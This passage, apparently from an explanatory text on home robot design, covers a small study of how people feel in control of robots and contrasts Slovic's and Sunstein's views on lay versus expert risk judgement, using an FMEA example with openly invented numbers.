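| An outside professional steers it remotely | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the professional |

People can still feel in control of a robot that acts on its own. An outsider's involvement reduced the feeling of control more than autonomy did, and people felt clearly more in control of a robot they had taught themselves than of the manufacturer's robot. However, participants read that they could take over the taught robot with a controller whenever they were unhappy with it, while the description of the manufacturer's robot didn't mention this option. Some of the difference may therefore come from being able to intervene, not from having taught the robot.

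Participants also ranked the four robots for particular tasks. For watering plants and fetching the post, the two robots that act alone were the most popular. For feeding the dog and playing board games with an ill mother, people most often wanted to steer the robot themselves. They disagreed about whether a stranger or an autonomous robot was the next best choice, and one participant compared the stranger to a pet sitter.

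People overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves for fetching medication and making a snack for a child with allergies, and the manufacturer's autonomous robot came last. They also wanted to be more involved when a robot helped with a task than when a person did.

The sample was small and narrow. The researchers recruited all 21 participants at one American university. Eighteen were women, and all were under 35. Nobody used a robot, and the researchers dropped two of the eight tasks because participants found them confusing. Older or disabled people, who may depend more on such a robot, could have quite different preferences.

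Doing what the participants asked also carries a risk. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which greater autonomy made a robot better at grasping objects but made users feel less in control. Some participants in Yang and colleagues' own study doubted that they could steer the robot well. A parent operating a robot from the office could easily knock over a glass or misread a label through its camera, so giving the parent more control could make the child less safe.

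A designer could separate deciding what to serve from physically preparing it. The parent could choose the ingredients and approve a photograph of the packet before the robot prepares the snack. This might satisfy people who mainly want to decide what their child eats, but not someone who doubts that the robot can read the packet. The designer therefore needs to find out which worry is behind the preference.

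### Should designers follow the public or the data?

Designers who use lay people's priorities take a position in an old dispute about public policy. Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* that lay people sometimes lack information but have a richer idea of risk than experts. They consider whether a danger is voluntary, whether they can control it and whether it could kill many people at once. He regarded these as legitimate concerns that expert assessments often leave out.

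The legal scholar Cass Sunstein focused more on people's mistakes. In *Risk and Reason* (2002), he argued that people pay too much attention to dangers that come easily to mind, and can almost ignore probability when an outcome frightens them. A government that follows these fears may spend heavily on small dangers while larger ones go on hurting people. He wanted officials to compare costs and benefits as a check on public alarm.

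The two positions would lead to different decisions about the home robot. Suppose 100,000 homes have one. Each year, the robots injure one child by dropping a knife and put 20 adults in hospital by moving medicine. The maker can afford to fix only one problem, and parents demand that it fix the knife problem. Sunstein's argument implies that the maker should fix the medicine problem, because fixing the more vivid danger would still leave 20 people going to hospital each year. Slovic's argument gives the maker a reason to listen to the parents, since the adults chose to live with a robot and the child didn't.

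The maker could show the parents both figures and ask them again. If some change their minds, they had the facts wrong, as Sunstein would suspect. Parents who still put the child first are expressing a value, and more data won't settle whether they are right. The maker would still have to decide whether one child's injury should outweigh 20 adults' hospital stays.

One compromise is to take the values from the public and the probabilities from data. To see how well this works in the FMEA example, suppose a household gives the severity scores after talking to a pharmacist. The occurrence scores come from the robot's logs, and the detection scores come from a trial in which nobody told people to watch the robot. All the numbers are invented.

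| Failure | Severity, from the household | Occurrence, from logs | Detection, from the trial | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to load the dishwasher | 2 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| Drops a knife near a child | 10 | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| Moves medicine without telling anyone | 8 | 4 | 9 | 288 |
| Constantly asks for permission | 4 | 9 | 1 | 36 |

The compromise improves the scores. The household now knows that a missed tablet is serious, and has said that constant questions bother it more than the engineers assumed. But the scores now rank those questions as worse than a knife dropped near a child. Few parents would accept that order, even though the household answered honestly and the logs are accurate. The problem arises because a scale from 1 to 10 doesn't let the household say that a dropped knife is thousands of times worse than a question.

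Designers would do better to ask the household about trade-offs. Suppose it would put up with 200,000 needless questions to prevent one dropped knife. The robot asks 50 needless questions a day, or 18,250 a year, and drops a knife near the child once in five years. The dropped knives then count for as much as 40,000 questions a year, so they are the bigger problem. If a better gripper cut the rate to once in 20 years, they would count for only 10,000, and the questions would become the bigger problem. People may find it hard to answer such trade-offs consistently, but the resulting priorities would at least be based on their answers.

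The trade-off also depends on who answers. The owner can answer for himself about questions and plates, but he is also answering for the child and any dinner guest. A maker that surveys only its customers will miss the values of people who never agreed to be near the robot.

Probabilities also contain value judgements. Slovic used the example of American coal mines between 1950 and 1970, when accidental deaths fell per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner. Whether mining became safer depends on which figure matters more. Similarly, a new robot might drop half as many knives for every 1,000 it picks up, but handle knives twice as often. Its maker could advertise it as twice as safe, even though it would drop as many knives in the family's home as before.

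Data are also weakest for the rarest failures. If the robot handles 3,000 knives in tests without dropping one, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The maker could use any figure from zero to one in 1,000 without contradicting the tests, and a family with a small child would probably want a more cautious figure than the maker's sales department would.
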